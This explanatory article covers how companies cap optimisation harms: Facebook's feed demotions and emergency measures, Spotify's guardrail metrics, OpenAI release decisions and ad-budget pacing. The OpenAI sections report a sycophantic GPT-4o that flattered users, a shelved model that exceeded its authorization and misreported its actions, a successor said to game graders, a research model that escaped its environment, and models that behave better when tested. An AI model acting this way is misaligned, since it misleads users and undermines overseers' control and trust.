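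In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that the downsides of relying on engagement for sensitive subjects had come to outweigh the benefits. He also said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that this is why the company has an integrity team.

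In *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report that Facebook held back fixes because of concern about political backlash as well as engagement. Facebook denied withholding changes because of their potential impact on any one political party, but the reporters dispute this on the basis of internal documents.

### Penalties on a score with no maximum

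Facebook also tried to limit harmful posts by demoting them, for example by halving a post's score. An average post had a few hundred points, so this was usually enough to push it far down the feed. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached as much as a billion, so a halved score could still put a post at the top. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," an employee wrote. Facebook would have had to halve a score of a billion 21 times to bring it below 500.

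Facebook could have avoided the problem by capping the score before applying the penalty, or by keeping demoted posts out of the top positions.

Facebook also weighted live videos up to 600 times to encourage people to broadcast, and an internal document linked this to the "ultra-rapid virality" of several low-quality videos. The company capped the weight at 60 times immediately after the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook did not respond to their questions about it.

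### Temporary limits around the 2020 election

Facebook prepared emergency limits, which it called "break the glass" measures, for the 2020 presidential election. It restricted the spread of live videos that its software predicted were about the election, and automatically removed some suspected violations on weaker evidence than usual. After the vote, Zuckerberg ordered extra weight for an existing score of news quality, which put major newspapers ahead of more extreme sites, according to The Week's *Facebook's amoral algorithms*.

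The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) cites an internal spreadsheet showing that Facebook rolled back as many as 22 of the measures at some point after the election. On January 6, rioters began entering the Capitol just after 2 p.m. Fortune (2021) reported that managers approved several further measures, including limits on how fast certain videos could spread, only at emergency meetings later that day.

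Rosen called it "absurd" to blame the riot on how Facebook handled one part of its election plan, and instead blamed the people who broke the law and those who incited them. He also wrote that the company turned some measures off gradually, as warning signs such as spikes in reported content subsided, and left many others on through Inauguration Day. His account is compatible with the spreadsheet, since Facebook had dozens of measures. None of the evidence shows that keeping all of them would have prevented the riot.

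There is better evidence about what the measures did to the feed. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used data from Meta to study views of links to more than a thousand news sources. It found that the share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period starting on November 3, 2020, and had risen again by March 2021. The timing fits the 63 emergency changes to the feed, but Meta has not published exact start and end dates for most of them, so the estimate can't separate the effect of one change from another or rule out other causes. A surge in election misinformation could also have hidden part of their effect.

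### Experiments on the feed

Outside academics and Meta researchers ran a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the same election. They recruited consenting adults in the United States, changed the feeds of a random subset, and surveyed people before and after.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes an experiment that replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones for three months. Participants spent substantially less time on both platforms. An employee's presentation from May 2018 had described the same effect, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. On Facebook, the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, according to Iyer's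 *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). The researchers found no significant effect on political polarization, knowledge of the election or political participation.

A second experiment removed every reshared post from participants' feeds. This reduced political news and content from untrustworthy sources, again with no significant change in polarization. It also reduced time spent on Facebook by about 5%. People with ordinary feeds spent 73% more time there than the average US user, and those without reshares spent 64% more (1.64 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.95). Limiting reshares might therefore meaningfully reduce the attention Facebook can sell to advertisers, though removing all of them goes much further than the integrity team had proposed.

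Other changes also had little effect on opinion. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports an experiment that cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. None of eight measures of attitudes changed. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports that removing political ads for six weeks also had no detectable effects.

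In the most direct test of a limit on misinformation, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues cut by about 70% the content people saw in their feeds from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. They detected no effects on beliefs or attitudes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this content. But the change amounted to only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, according to Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Exposure was also uneven, with 23% of Facebook accounts receiving nearly 80% of such content.

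The emergency measures complicate these results because they changed the ordinary feeds used as the comparison. Courthouse News reported that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said the researchers had not widely discussed the changes. In the chronological experiment, the ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency measures cut such content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment, the normal ranked feed would still have had about 22% less than the chronological one (0.591 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78). This adjustment is rough because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and the measures were in place for only part of the experiment. It suggests that the ranking reduced such content in normal times, but by less than the published figure.

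A larger gap is that the experiments don't show how a ranking change affects the people who write the posts. Peretti and the political parties complained that the 2018 change had altered what they chose to publish. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand readers doesn't change that incentive, because publishers still write for everyone else. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this objection to the chronological experiment. The experiments also compared each altered feed with the 2020 ranking, and none brought back the ranking that Facebook used before 2018. The experiments are good evidence that a few months of a different feed did little to change people's politics, but they can't show whether MSI made political content worse.

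### The proxy, the weights and the cost of a limit

Facebook could correct a bad weight once it was willing to, and the angry reaction shows that a correction could have no downside. Facebook delayed that correction mainly because it was reluctant to judge emotions. The deeper problem was using interactions as a proxy. Counting them can't distinguish a conversation from a fight, so every weight that rewards comments also rewards provoking them.

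Facebook's refusal to extend the reshare limit is the clearest case of it being unwilling, rather than unable, to act. The limit reduced false content in early tests, but Zuckerberg would extend it only if this caused no material loss of MSI. YouTube, by contrast, uses floors that change the ranking to protect a secondary metric. Views of untrustworthy news fell after the election, which suggests that Facebook could also have met a stricter standard if it had been willing to keep one. Some employees said the company dropped the emergency measures for the sake of growth, according to reporting that Bagchi and colleagues cite.

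Meta has since given up one of the measurements that such a standard would need. The 2020 experiment used the company's outside fact-checkers to identify untrustworthy sources, and Meta ended the fact-checking program in the United States in April 2025. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that the limit they tested "is no longer possible" there.

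## Spotify and OpenAI: metrics that can stop a release

Companies usually use guardrail metrics to stop changes that improve the objective but damage something else, the opposite of Facebook's use. The music-streaming company Spotify has published the rule it uses to decide which changes to release and the statistics behind it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has described how it released an update in April 2025 that had done well in tests, then withdrew it within days. In September 2026 it canceled the launch of another model because of that model's test results.

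### Success metrics and guardrail metrics

Teams pair guardrail metrics with success metrics, which are the measures they want a change to improve. Schultzberg's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* gives the example of an online grocery store that adds an express checkout with a short list of items. If this raises the number of orders from 1,000 to 1,100 a day but lowers the average order value from $50 to $44, the success metric rises by 10% while daily sales fall from $50,000 to $48,400. A guardrail on average order value would catch this problem.

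A guardrail metric can also show that a gain in one part of an app came from a loss in another. Schultzberg warns that moving activity around an app can become "a form of sophisticated procrastination". If people click more on a redesigned "Recommended For You" section only because they have stopped using "Best Sellers", the company has gained little.

An A/B test can only estimate these effects, because two random groups of users would differ slightly even if neither got the change. Analysts therefore report a confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data. The interval gets narrower as more users take part.

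### Two tests for harm

An inferiority test checks for evidence that a change makes a metric worse, and the change passes if there is none. In a non-inferiority test, the change passes only if there is evidence that any harm is smaller than a margin the team sets in advance.

Suppose the guardrail is total sales and the margin is 1%. A change passes the inferiority test if the upper end of the confidence interval for its effect on sales is above zero, since the data are then compatible with no harm. It passes the non-inferiority test if the lower end is above −1%, since the data then rule out a loss of more than 1%.

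| Confidence interval for the effect on sales | Inferiority test | Non-inferiority test, 1% margin |
|---|---|---|
| −1.4% to +0.6% | passes | fails |
| −0.8% to +0.4% | passes | passes |
| −0.8% to −0.2% | fails | passes |

A change with an interval from −1.4% to +0.6% may have done no harm, or it may have reduced sales by more than 1%. The team can still release it under the inferiority test, but under the non-inferiority test it must collect more data or give up the change. With an interval from −0.8% to −0.2%, sales have almost certainly fallen, but by less than the team said it would accept.

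Non-inferiority tests therefore give teams a reason to run larger experiments, because a small experiment will usually fail the test. A team can pass an inferiority test even with an experiment too small to detect anything.

Schultzberg thinks non-inferiority tests protect better, but they require more planning, and new teams often struggle to choose a margin. Spotify lets these teams start with inferiority tests, and almost all of them use non-inferiority tests for their guardrails within a year. Schultzberg sees the main benefit as forcing a team, when it sets a margin, to say how much of one metric it would give up for another.

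### Spotify's rule for shipping a change

Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* summarizes a 2024 paper by Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg on how the company turns many test results into one decision. Its software recommends releasing a change only if all of these conditions hold:

- At least one success metric has significantly improved.
- Every guardrail metric has passed its non-inferiority test.
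- No success, guardrail or "deterioration" metric shows evidence of getting worse.
- No quality test shows that the experiment itself was faulty.

Spotify adds deterioration metrics, which are critical business measures, to every experiment and uses inferiority tests to check whether they have got worse. It also runs quality tests, which look for problems such as groups of the wrong size. If a large experiment should have split users evenly but put 52% in one group, the assignment has probably gone wrong, and the other results can't be trusted.

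Under this rule, guardrail metrics must pass both kinds of test. A change with an interval from −0.8% to −0.2% would fail, even though the loss is within the margin, because the interval is clear evidence of a loss.

The more success metrics a team tests, the more likely a useless change is to appear to improve at least one by luck. With ten independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false improvement, that chance is about 40%. Spotify therefore requires stronger evidence for each success metric when there are several. It doesn't do this for guardrails, because a change has to pass all of them, so adding another only makes a release harder.

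Guardrails can also block good changes. If each non-inferiority test has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, that change has a 33% chance of passing five independent tests (0.8⁵) and an 11% chance of passing ten. Spotify therefore includes enough users in its experiments that each test rarely fails a harmless change. With five guardrails and one success metric, each of the six tests can have about a 3.3% chance of wrongly failing a good change if the overall chance is to stay within 20%. At the usual 5% significance level, this requires roughly twice as many users as a single test with a 20% chance of that error.

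This gives teams a reason to keep the list of guardrails short, but a metric that isn't on the list can't stop a release, however badly the change affects it.

Schultzberg reports that guardrails trigger rollbacks in 42% of Spotify's experiments, which suggests that they are often binding. He doesn't break the figure down, so we can't tell how many of the changes were real trade-offs. Some were probably bugs, which Spotify says its deterioration tests help to find, and a few may have been false alarms. The rule is also a soft limit, because Spotify's software only recommends a decision. The company accepts that the rule won't suit every case, such as when the choice depends on something the experiment can't measure.

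### Small losses that add up

The rule applies to each change separately. Suppose a company releases twenty changes in a year, and each one lowers a guardrail metric by 0.5%. Every loss is within a 1% margin, but together they lower the metric by about 9.5% (1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.095).

The chance that such a change passes depends on the size of the experiment. The table shows this chance for each test when the change actually worsens the metric by 0.5%, the margin is 1%, and both tests use a 5% significance level.

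| Size of experiment | Typical error in the estimate | Passes inferiority test | Passes non-inferiority test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 points | 74% | 26% | 26% |
| 4 times as many users | 0.25 points | 36% | 64% | 36% |
| 16 times as many users | 0.125 points | 1% | 99% | 1% |

The inferiority test usually fails to detect the loss in a small experiment. In a very large one, the non-inferiority test almost always passes the change, which is correct because the loss is smaller than the margin. Requiring both tests, as Spotify does, gives much better protection when experiments are large. At other sizes, many of these changes still pass, and more would pass if Spotify required stronger evidence to call a change a deterioration.

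Other releases may raise the guardrail metric and offset some of the losses. But teams choose changes for their effect on success metrics. If a success metric tends to rise when a guardrail metric falls, as clicks on YouTube rose when titles became less accurate, most of those changes will lower the guardrail metric.

Using a tighter margin to keep the total loss from twenty releases below 1% would mean a margin of about 0.05% for each release. The estimates would have to be 20 times as precise, which takes about 400 times as many users. It is usually more practical to keep a small group of users on the old version for the whole year and compare them with everyone else at the end. This measures the combined effect directly, but by then the company has already released all twenty changes and has to work out which ones caused any loss.

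### Harm that appears after the test

Some harms take longer to appear than an experiment lasts. Suppose a change makes people use an app 1% more but irritates them, so that an extra 0.2% of the remaining users leave each week. After two weeks, total use is still up about 0.6%. After five weeks the gain has disappeared, and after a year total use is down 9%. Adding more users to a two-week test would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.6% gain.

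Short tests can also make a good change look bad. Views fell at first when YouTube switched to optimizing for watch time, so a guardrail on views would have blocked the change.

A company can learn how far to trust early results by running some experiments for months and comparing the early effects with the later ones. Even a strong correlation between the two across many past changes is weak evidence about an unusual change. If most past changes were small adjustments to a page layout, their results are little help in predicting the later effects of a change that gradually alters what people expect from the product.

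OpenAI gave a version of this problem as its first explanation for what went wrong with ChatGPT in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed at pleasing users whether or not the users were right. The responses flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In a case that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* attributes to Bloomberg, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

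OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's conversations with ChatGPT change over time. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. It explains that the company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, and these are scored with a set of reward signals. Training then makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals measure such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

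The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, and in some cases memory made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

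Training changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan, and the reward signals give a candid reply 8 points and a flattering reply 6. Three changes to training each add 0.8 points to the flattering reply. Any one of them leaves the candid reply ahead by 8 to 6.8, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 8.4 to 8. The primary signal still scores the candid reply higher by the same margin as before, but it no longer determines which reply gets the higher total.

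A large enough experiment could have detected each of the twenty small losses in the earlier example. Here, testing each change separately might show no loss at all, however many users took part, and only a test of the combined model could reveal the problem. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before releasing it, but none of its tests measured sycophancy.

### Why the checks let it through

OpenAI checked a model in several ways before releasing it. Offline evaluations tested its mathematics, coding, conversation and personality on fixed sets of questions. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on harm that a malicious user might try to cause. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". A small A/B test compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

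The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about a change in tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

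The company therefore had to decide whether to launch an update that had good numbers but had also drawn a vague warning. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

The good A/B test results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn more thumbs-up ratings and then used those ratings as one of the test's measures. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better in both training and the test, so the test result doesn't independently confirm the training result. Goodhart's law is a reason to choose guardrail metrics that training doesn't directly reward.

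Spotify's rule wouldn't have stopped the update either. Under it, user ratings would have been the success metric and the existing evaluations the guardrails, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that any of them got significantly worse. Stricter margins would have made no difference without a metric for sycophancy.

A tester could build such a metric by asking the model to mark the same essays twice, once as the user's work and once as a stranger's, and measuring how much higher the user's marks are. A company could then require evidence that an update doesn't raise this difference by more than a set margin. That would catch inflated praise but might miss a model that encourages someone's anger, which OpenAI also described in the April model.

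The testers could notice problems that no one had thought to measure, which makes human judgment useful as a guardrail. It is also easy to overrule, because a tester who says that a model feels wrong can't state how large the problem is or how certain they are. OpenAI treated the testers' comments as a soft limit and launched the model anyway.

### The rollback and the new rules

OpenAI monitored the updated model over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that its behavior was unacceptable. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

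OpenAI could roll back the model because it still had a working earlier version. Monitoring after release limited how long people used the faulty model, but it couldn't undo the advice they had already received. Far more people used the model in the few days between launch and rollback than during the A/B test.

OpenAI then promised to treat behavior problems, including issues with deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this based on imperfect measurements or testers' judgment, even if the A/B test looked good. Previously, it had used its evaluations of deception and hallucination (made-up facts) mainly to track progress, so a bad result didn't directly block a release.

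The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It promised to explain the known limitations of updates, including small ones. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

In its earlier account, OpenAI had also proposed giving users more control, such as a choice between several default personalities. That could help people who dislike flattery, but it does less for those who enjoy being told they are right. OpenAI's A/B test had indicated that people liked the sycophantic model.

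The promise to block launches over behavior matters more, because it makes acceptable behavior a constraint that even a popular model has to meet.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned an October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model that could do more complex tasks without human help. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the company was scrapping the release because of concerns researchers raised during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed the decision on September 28.

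Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that Astra was less "lazy" than before but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it reported its work to users. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, the Journal reported that Astra was more deceptive than the previous model, including in cases where it did not accurately disclose its actions. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model would go beyond what someone had asked for without asking for further directions.

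The combination matters because people let such a model work without watching every step. If a model exceeds its instructions but reports this accurately, the user can notice and reverse the action, but may not find out if its reports are unreliable.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the company's process from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's Japanese-language article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarizes the release rules. A model moves from research to employee use, then to public use. Before each move, a safety review covers both the model and the safeguards around it. If the evidence isn't good enough, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release.

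Before OpenAI employees can use a model for ordinary work, testers check it for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. They also replay records of past work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see how the new model tends to behave. A public release requires further tests, including tests by outside organizations for the most capable models. OpenAI also reviews warnings from its monitoring of employees' use of the model. These warnings provide evidence from real tasks, which the small A/B test in 2025 could provide only through ratings and usage figures.

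### What changed between 2025 and 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, covered scope and honesty directly, so nobody had to argue for delaying the launch based on a feeling that the model was slightly off. In 2025, the nearest equivalent was a set of comments about tone.

The results could also block a launch. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI had promised to treat deception, among other behaviors, as a reason to block one, and it did so here. Astra's improvement on laziness didn't make up for its failures elsewhere.

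Other pressures may have influenced the decision. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model broke out of its isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI responded by tightening its requirements for training, testing and release. A model that acts beyond its authority was therefore a more obvious danger in September 2026 than a flattering chatbot had seemed in April 2025. The case shows that OpenAI would cancel a launch over alignment results under those conditions. It is harder to judge whether it would do so for a less alarming behavior with a competitor about to launch.

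Shelving Astra is a stronger sign of a binding limit than withdrawing GPT-4o's update, because it meant giving up an expected product before the public had experienced any problem. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update and restored an earlier model after people had complained.

### After a model fails

OpenAI released a successor seven weeks later. Its safety documentation, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is dated November 17. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the released version highly intelligent but poor at working out what a user wanted. He thought it pursued whatever an automated grader would score highly and often expanded the task, and he wrote that it "seems pretty misaligned to me". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with".

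We can't conclude from one commentator's impression that GPT-6.2 should have failed its tests. A release threshold sets only a minimum standard, so the new version may have improved enough to pass and still behave badly at times.

Repeated attempts can weaken a threshold, though. Suppose an unacceptable model has a 10% chance of passing a set of tests by luck. If a developer tests up to five such models, stopping when one passes, the chance that one passes is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). The risk grows if engineers use the failed results to train the next version, because they may fix the behavior that the tests measure and leave similar behavior that the tests miss. There is no evidence that GPT-6.2 passed for either reason. A developer can reduce both risks by keeping some tests hidden from the people who train the models and replacing those tests after a failure.

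Tests of a model's honesty can also be unreliable if the model recognizes that it is being tested, an ability that OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) calls "eval-awareness". Such a model could behave better during the test than it does in use. The document therefore also covers monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. It acknowledges that each method has shortcomings.

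Whether a model can be used inside the company is a separate decision from whether to block its public release. OpenAI's employees use new models at work before the public gets them, and during that period a model can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company too, but described the bar for releasing them to users as "extremely high".

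Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. OpenAI sets the standard, runs many of the tests and earns money from the release. A safety committee on the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process, according to 日本時事新聞, but the committee is part of the same organization. The threshold is a soft limit for OpenAI as a whole, even if the team building a model can't override it.

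Jain named the behaviors that fell short but gave no figures for the size of the shortfall or how much would have been acceptable. If OpenAI published a margin for each behavior before testing, as Spotify's teams set theirs before an experiment, outsiders could see whether a later model had met the same standard or the company had lowered it.

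## Advertising auctions: how budgets and cost targets are enforced

Online advertisers usually tell a platform how much it may spend and, often, how much each sale should cost on average. The platform's software then bids in auctions on their behalf. It enforces the cost target only loosely but can enforce the budget fairly strictly, although some charges arrive after the ads have stopped.

### How an ad auction works

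*A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) describes an advertiser who gives LinkedIn $1,000 to reach machine learning engineers. When a member with that job title opens LinkedIn, the software collects every campaign aimed at that person and runs an auction for the ad slot in the feed. It ranks the campaigns by bid and by each ad's predicted quality, such as the chance that the member will click on it.

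*Stability and Controllability of Revenue Systems via the Bode Approach* (Niu and Chen, 2025) multiplies each advertiser's bid by the chance of a click. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 per click and has a 3% chance of getting one, and another bids $4 with a 1% chance. Showing the first ad is worth 6 cents and showing the second is worth 4 cents, so the first wins. Its advertiser pays 6 cents in a first-price auction, or the runner-up's 4 cents in a second-price auction.

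In a second-price auction, an advertiser with plenty of money should bid what a click is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. With a limited budget, bidding full value may use up the money by noon, while a fixed lower bid may leave some unspent. The right bid depends on how many people will visit later and what rivals will bid, which the platform can estimate much better than the advertiser.

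Advertisers therefore hand over the bidding and state a goal. *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an advertiser who wants as many conversions as possible while spending at most $1,000 and paying no more than $5 for each. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase, and "ROS" stands for return on spend.

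### Skipping auctions or lowering bids

Pacing means spreading an advertiser's spending over a period. Without it, a restaurant advertising on the delivery app DoorDash could spend its whole budget early in the day and get fewer orders during the dinner rush, according to *Part 1* (Garg, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a post on DoorDash's engineering blog.

One way to pace a campaign is throttling, which means skipping some auctions at random. To halve a campaign's spending, the software enters the campaign in about half of the auctions it could have joined. *Dynamic Budget Throttling in Repeated Second-Price Auctions* (2024) lists Facebook, Google, LinkedIn and Yahoo among the platforms that have adopted throttling. The other way is bid shading, in which the campaign enters every auction but bids less.

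Suppose six clicks are for sale in second-price auctions, each worth $2 to an advertiser with a budget of $3.20. The highest rival bids are $0.40, $0.60, $0.80, $1.20, $1.60 and $1.80, so buying all six would cost $6.40. If the advertiser enters half the auctions at random, it gets three clicks for $3.20 on average. If it bids $1.54 in all of them, it wins the four cheapest clicks for $3.00.

Shading gets more clicks because it gives up the expensive ones first. That only helps if the expensive clicks are worth the same as the cheap ones. If rivals bid more for some people because those people buy more, and the advertiser's own predictions don't account for this, shading will shift the advertiser's budget toward worse customers. Throttling avoids this bias because it picks auctions at random.

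### The bid-shading rule

*Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets* introduced a family of strategies that adjust bids according to past spending. In a second-price auction, an advertiser who values a click at *v* bids

*v* / (1 + *m*),

where *m* starts at zero and rises when the campaign spends too fast. After each period, the software updates it:

new *m* = old *m* + step size × (actual spending − planned spending), or zero if that is negative.

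Suppose the plan is $10 an hour, the campaign spends $16 in the first hour, and the step size is 0.05. The software raises *m* from 0 to 0.05 × 6 = 0.3. A click worth $2 now gets a bid of $2 / 1.3, or $1.54. If the campaign spends $9 in the next hour, *m* falls to 0.25 and the bid rises to $1.60. If it spends only $2 in that hour, the formula gives −0.1, so the software sets *m* to zero and bids the click's full value. A negative *m* would mean bidding more than the click is worth to use up the budget.

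At *m* = 0.3, the campaign buys a click only if it brings at least $1.30 of value per dollar spent. The number *m* is the budget's shadow price, which the rule finds by trial and error, without forecasting the day's auctions.

Too large a step can make the bid swing back and forth. With a step of 0.5, the same overspend would raise *m* to 3 and cut the bid to $0.50. If spending then fell to $1 an hour, *m* would drop back to zero, the bid would return to $2, and the campaign would overspend again. Niu and Chen, in work done partly at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, found that a pacing loop without a well-designed controller is unstable because spending reacts strongly to small changes in bids. They say companies mostly tune these loops by trial and error, and propose calculating the settings with standard engineering methods.

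Pacing only steers spending toward the plan. To enforce the budget, the software also never bids more than the money left and stops entering auctions when there is none. Balseiro and colleagues therefore describe budgets as hard limits in practice.

When many advertisers pace at once, each one's bids change the prices the others face, and their multipliers may never settle. *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (2022) proves that even then, a natural form of pacing achieves on average at least half of the best possible total value across all advertisers, counting each one's value only up to its budget. The result holds for both first-price and second-price auctions. The guarantee is for the combined total, so an individual advertiser could still do badly.

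### Adding a limit on cost per sale

If an advertiser will pay $40 per sale on average, and the platform predicts that 5% of clicks lead to a sale, a click is worth $2. Because the limit applies to the average, a sale that costs $20 can offset one that costs $60. The software can therefore sometimes bid more than $2 for a click and still meet the target, since it wins many clicks for less than its bid.

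The software now must control both total spending and average cost. Balseiro and colleagues use *μ* for the pressure from the budget and *λ* for the pressure from the cost target, and update both after every auction. Their advertiser wants to maximize sales rather than profit, so *μ* replaces 1 + *m* in the earlier rule and can fall below 1.

The paper compares three designs for enforcing a budget and a cost target together. A joint controller calculates one bid from both constraints. A sequential system adjusts the bid for the cost target, then a separate budget controller scales the result. With minimum pacing, the two controllers each calculate a bid, and the platform uses the lower one.

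The sequential system can cancel its own cost limit. Suppose the campaign can bid up to $2.40 without exceeding its cost target, and up to $3 without exceeding its budget. The correct bid is $2.40, which leaves some of the budget unspent.

| Design | Formula for the bid | Bid it settles on |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | *v* (1 + *λ*) / (*μ* + *λ*) | $2.40 |
| Sequential | *v* × (1 + *λ*) / *λ* × 1 / *μ* | $3.00 |
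| Minimum | the lower of *v* (1 + *λ*) / *λ* and *v* / *μ* | $2.40 |

In the sequential system, the cost controller first proposes a bid of $2.40. The budget controller measures only spending, which is below plan, so it multiplies the bid by 1.25, raising it to $3. Sales now cost too much, so the cost controller cuts its proposal to $2, the click's value and the lowest bid its formula allows. The budget controller then multiplies this by 1.5, which brings the bid back to $3. The campaign spends its whole budget and pays more than the target for each sale, even though both controllers follow their rules.

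Under minimum pacing, raising the budget controller's proposal does not affect the bid when the cost controller's proposal is lower.

Companies have practical reasons to run separate controllers for budgets and cost targets. Budget pacing is older, and one team can usually provide it for every kind of campaign. Predicting sales works differently for search ads, videos and app installs, so several teams may handle cost targets, each with its own data and servers. Combining these systems into a joint controller can be prohibitively difficult, whereas taking the lower of the two controllers' bids needs very little coordination.

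### Theory and tests of minimum pacing

Balseiro and colleagues prove that minimum pacing does nearly as well as the joint controller over a long series of auctions. The proof assumes one advertiser whose auctions all come from the same distribution. With *T* auctions, both the value lost compared with the best strategy and the total overspend against the cost target grow roughly in proportion to √*T*, so four times as many auctions roughly double these errors and halve their average per auction. They also show that however engineers set up the sequential system, in some cases at least one of the two errors grows in proportion to *T*, so its average never improves.

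They also simulated a day of bidding for 105 campaigns, using data modeled on real auctions from a large platform. The benchmark in the last column is roughly the most value a campaign could get while staying within both limits.

| Design | Campaigns that met the cost target | Campaigns within 20% of it | Total value, relative to benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 62% | 80% | 88% |
| Minimum | 49% | 80% | 94% |
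| Sequential | 11% | 26% | 144% |

The sequential system bought more than the benchmark by breaking the cost limit. More than a fifth of its campaigns spent over twice the value they received. Its bids were also often unstable.

Minimum pacing is clearly the better way to run two separate controllers. But even the joint controller missed the cost target in 38% of campaigns, and a fifth missed it by more than 20%. Some of those errors might average out over a longer period, as the theory predicts. Advertisers should still treat a cost target as a soft limit, as Balseiro and colleagues say the industry usually does.

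Like LinkedIn's limit on unsubscriptions, all three designs rely on predictions. If 4% of clicks lead to a sale instead of the predicted 5%, an advertiser who pays $2 per click pays $50 per sale, but the controller calculates $40.

A platform may have its own limits to satisfy. *Pacing with ROI*, a 2026 paper on eBay's search ads, combines an advertiser's budget and required return with a minimum amount that eBay wants the campaign to spend. The minimum protects eBay's revenue but can conflict with the required return when good opportunities are scarce. In tests in eBay's ad system, the exact form of the return requirement materially changed how the benefits were split between advertisers and eBay. The paper's methods also consistently outperformed widely used controllers that correct for past and present spending errors but don't guarantee any return.

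In *Optimization-Based Budget Pacing in eBay Sponsored Search*, Chen, Nguyen and Gligorijevic (2024) tested a bid-shading method at eBay and found that it gave the platform flexible control over spending patterns. The 2026 work also covers what the advertiser gets for the money.

### DoorDash's late charges

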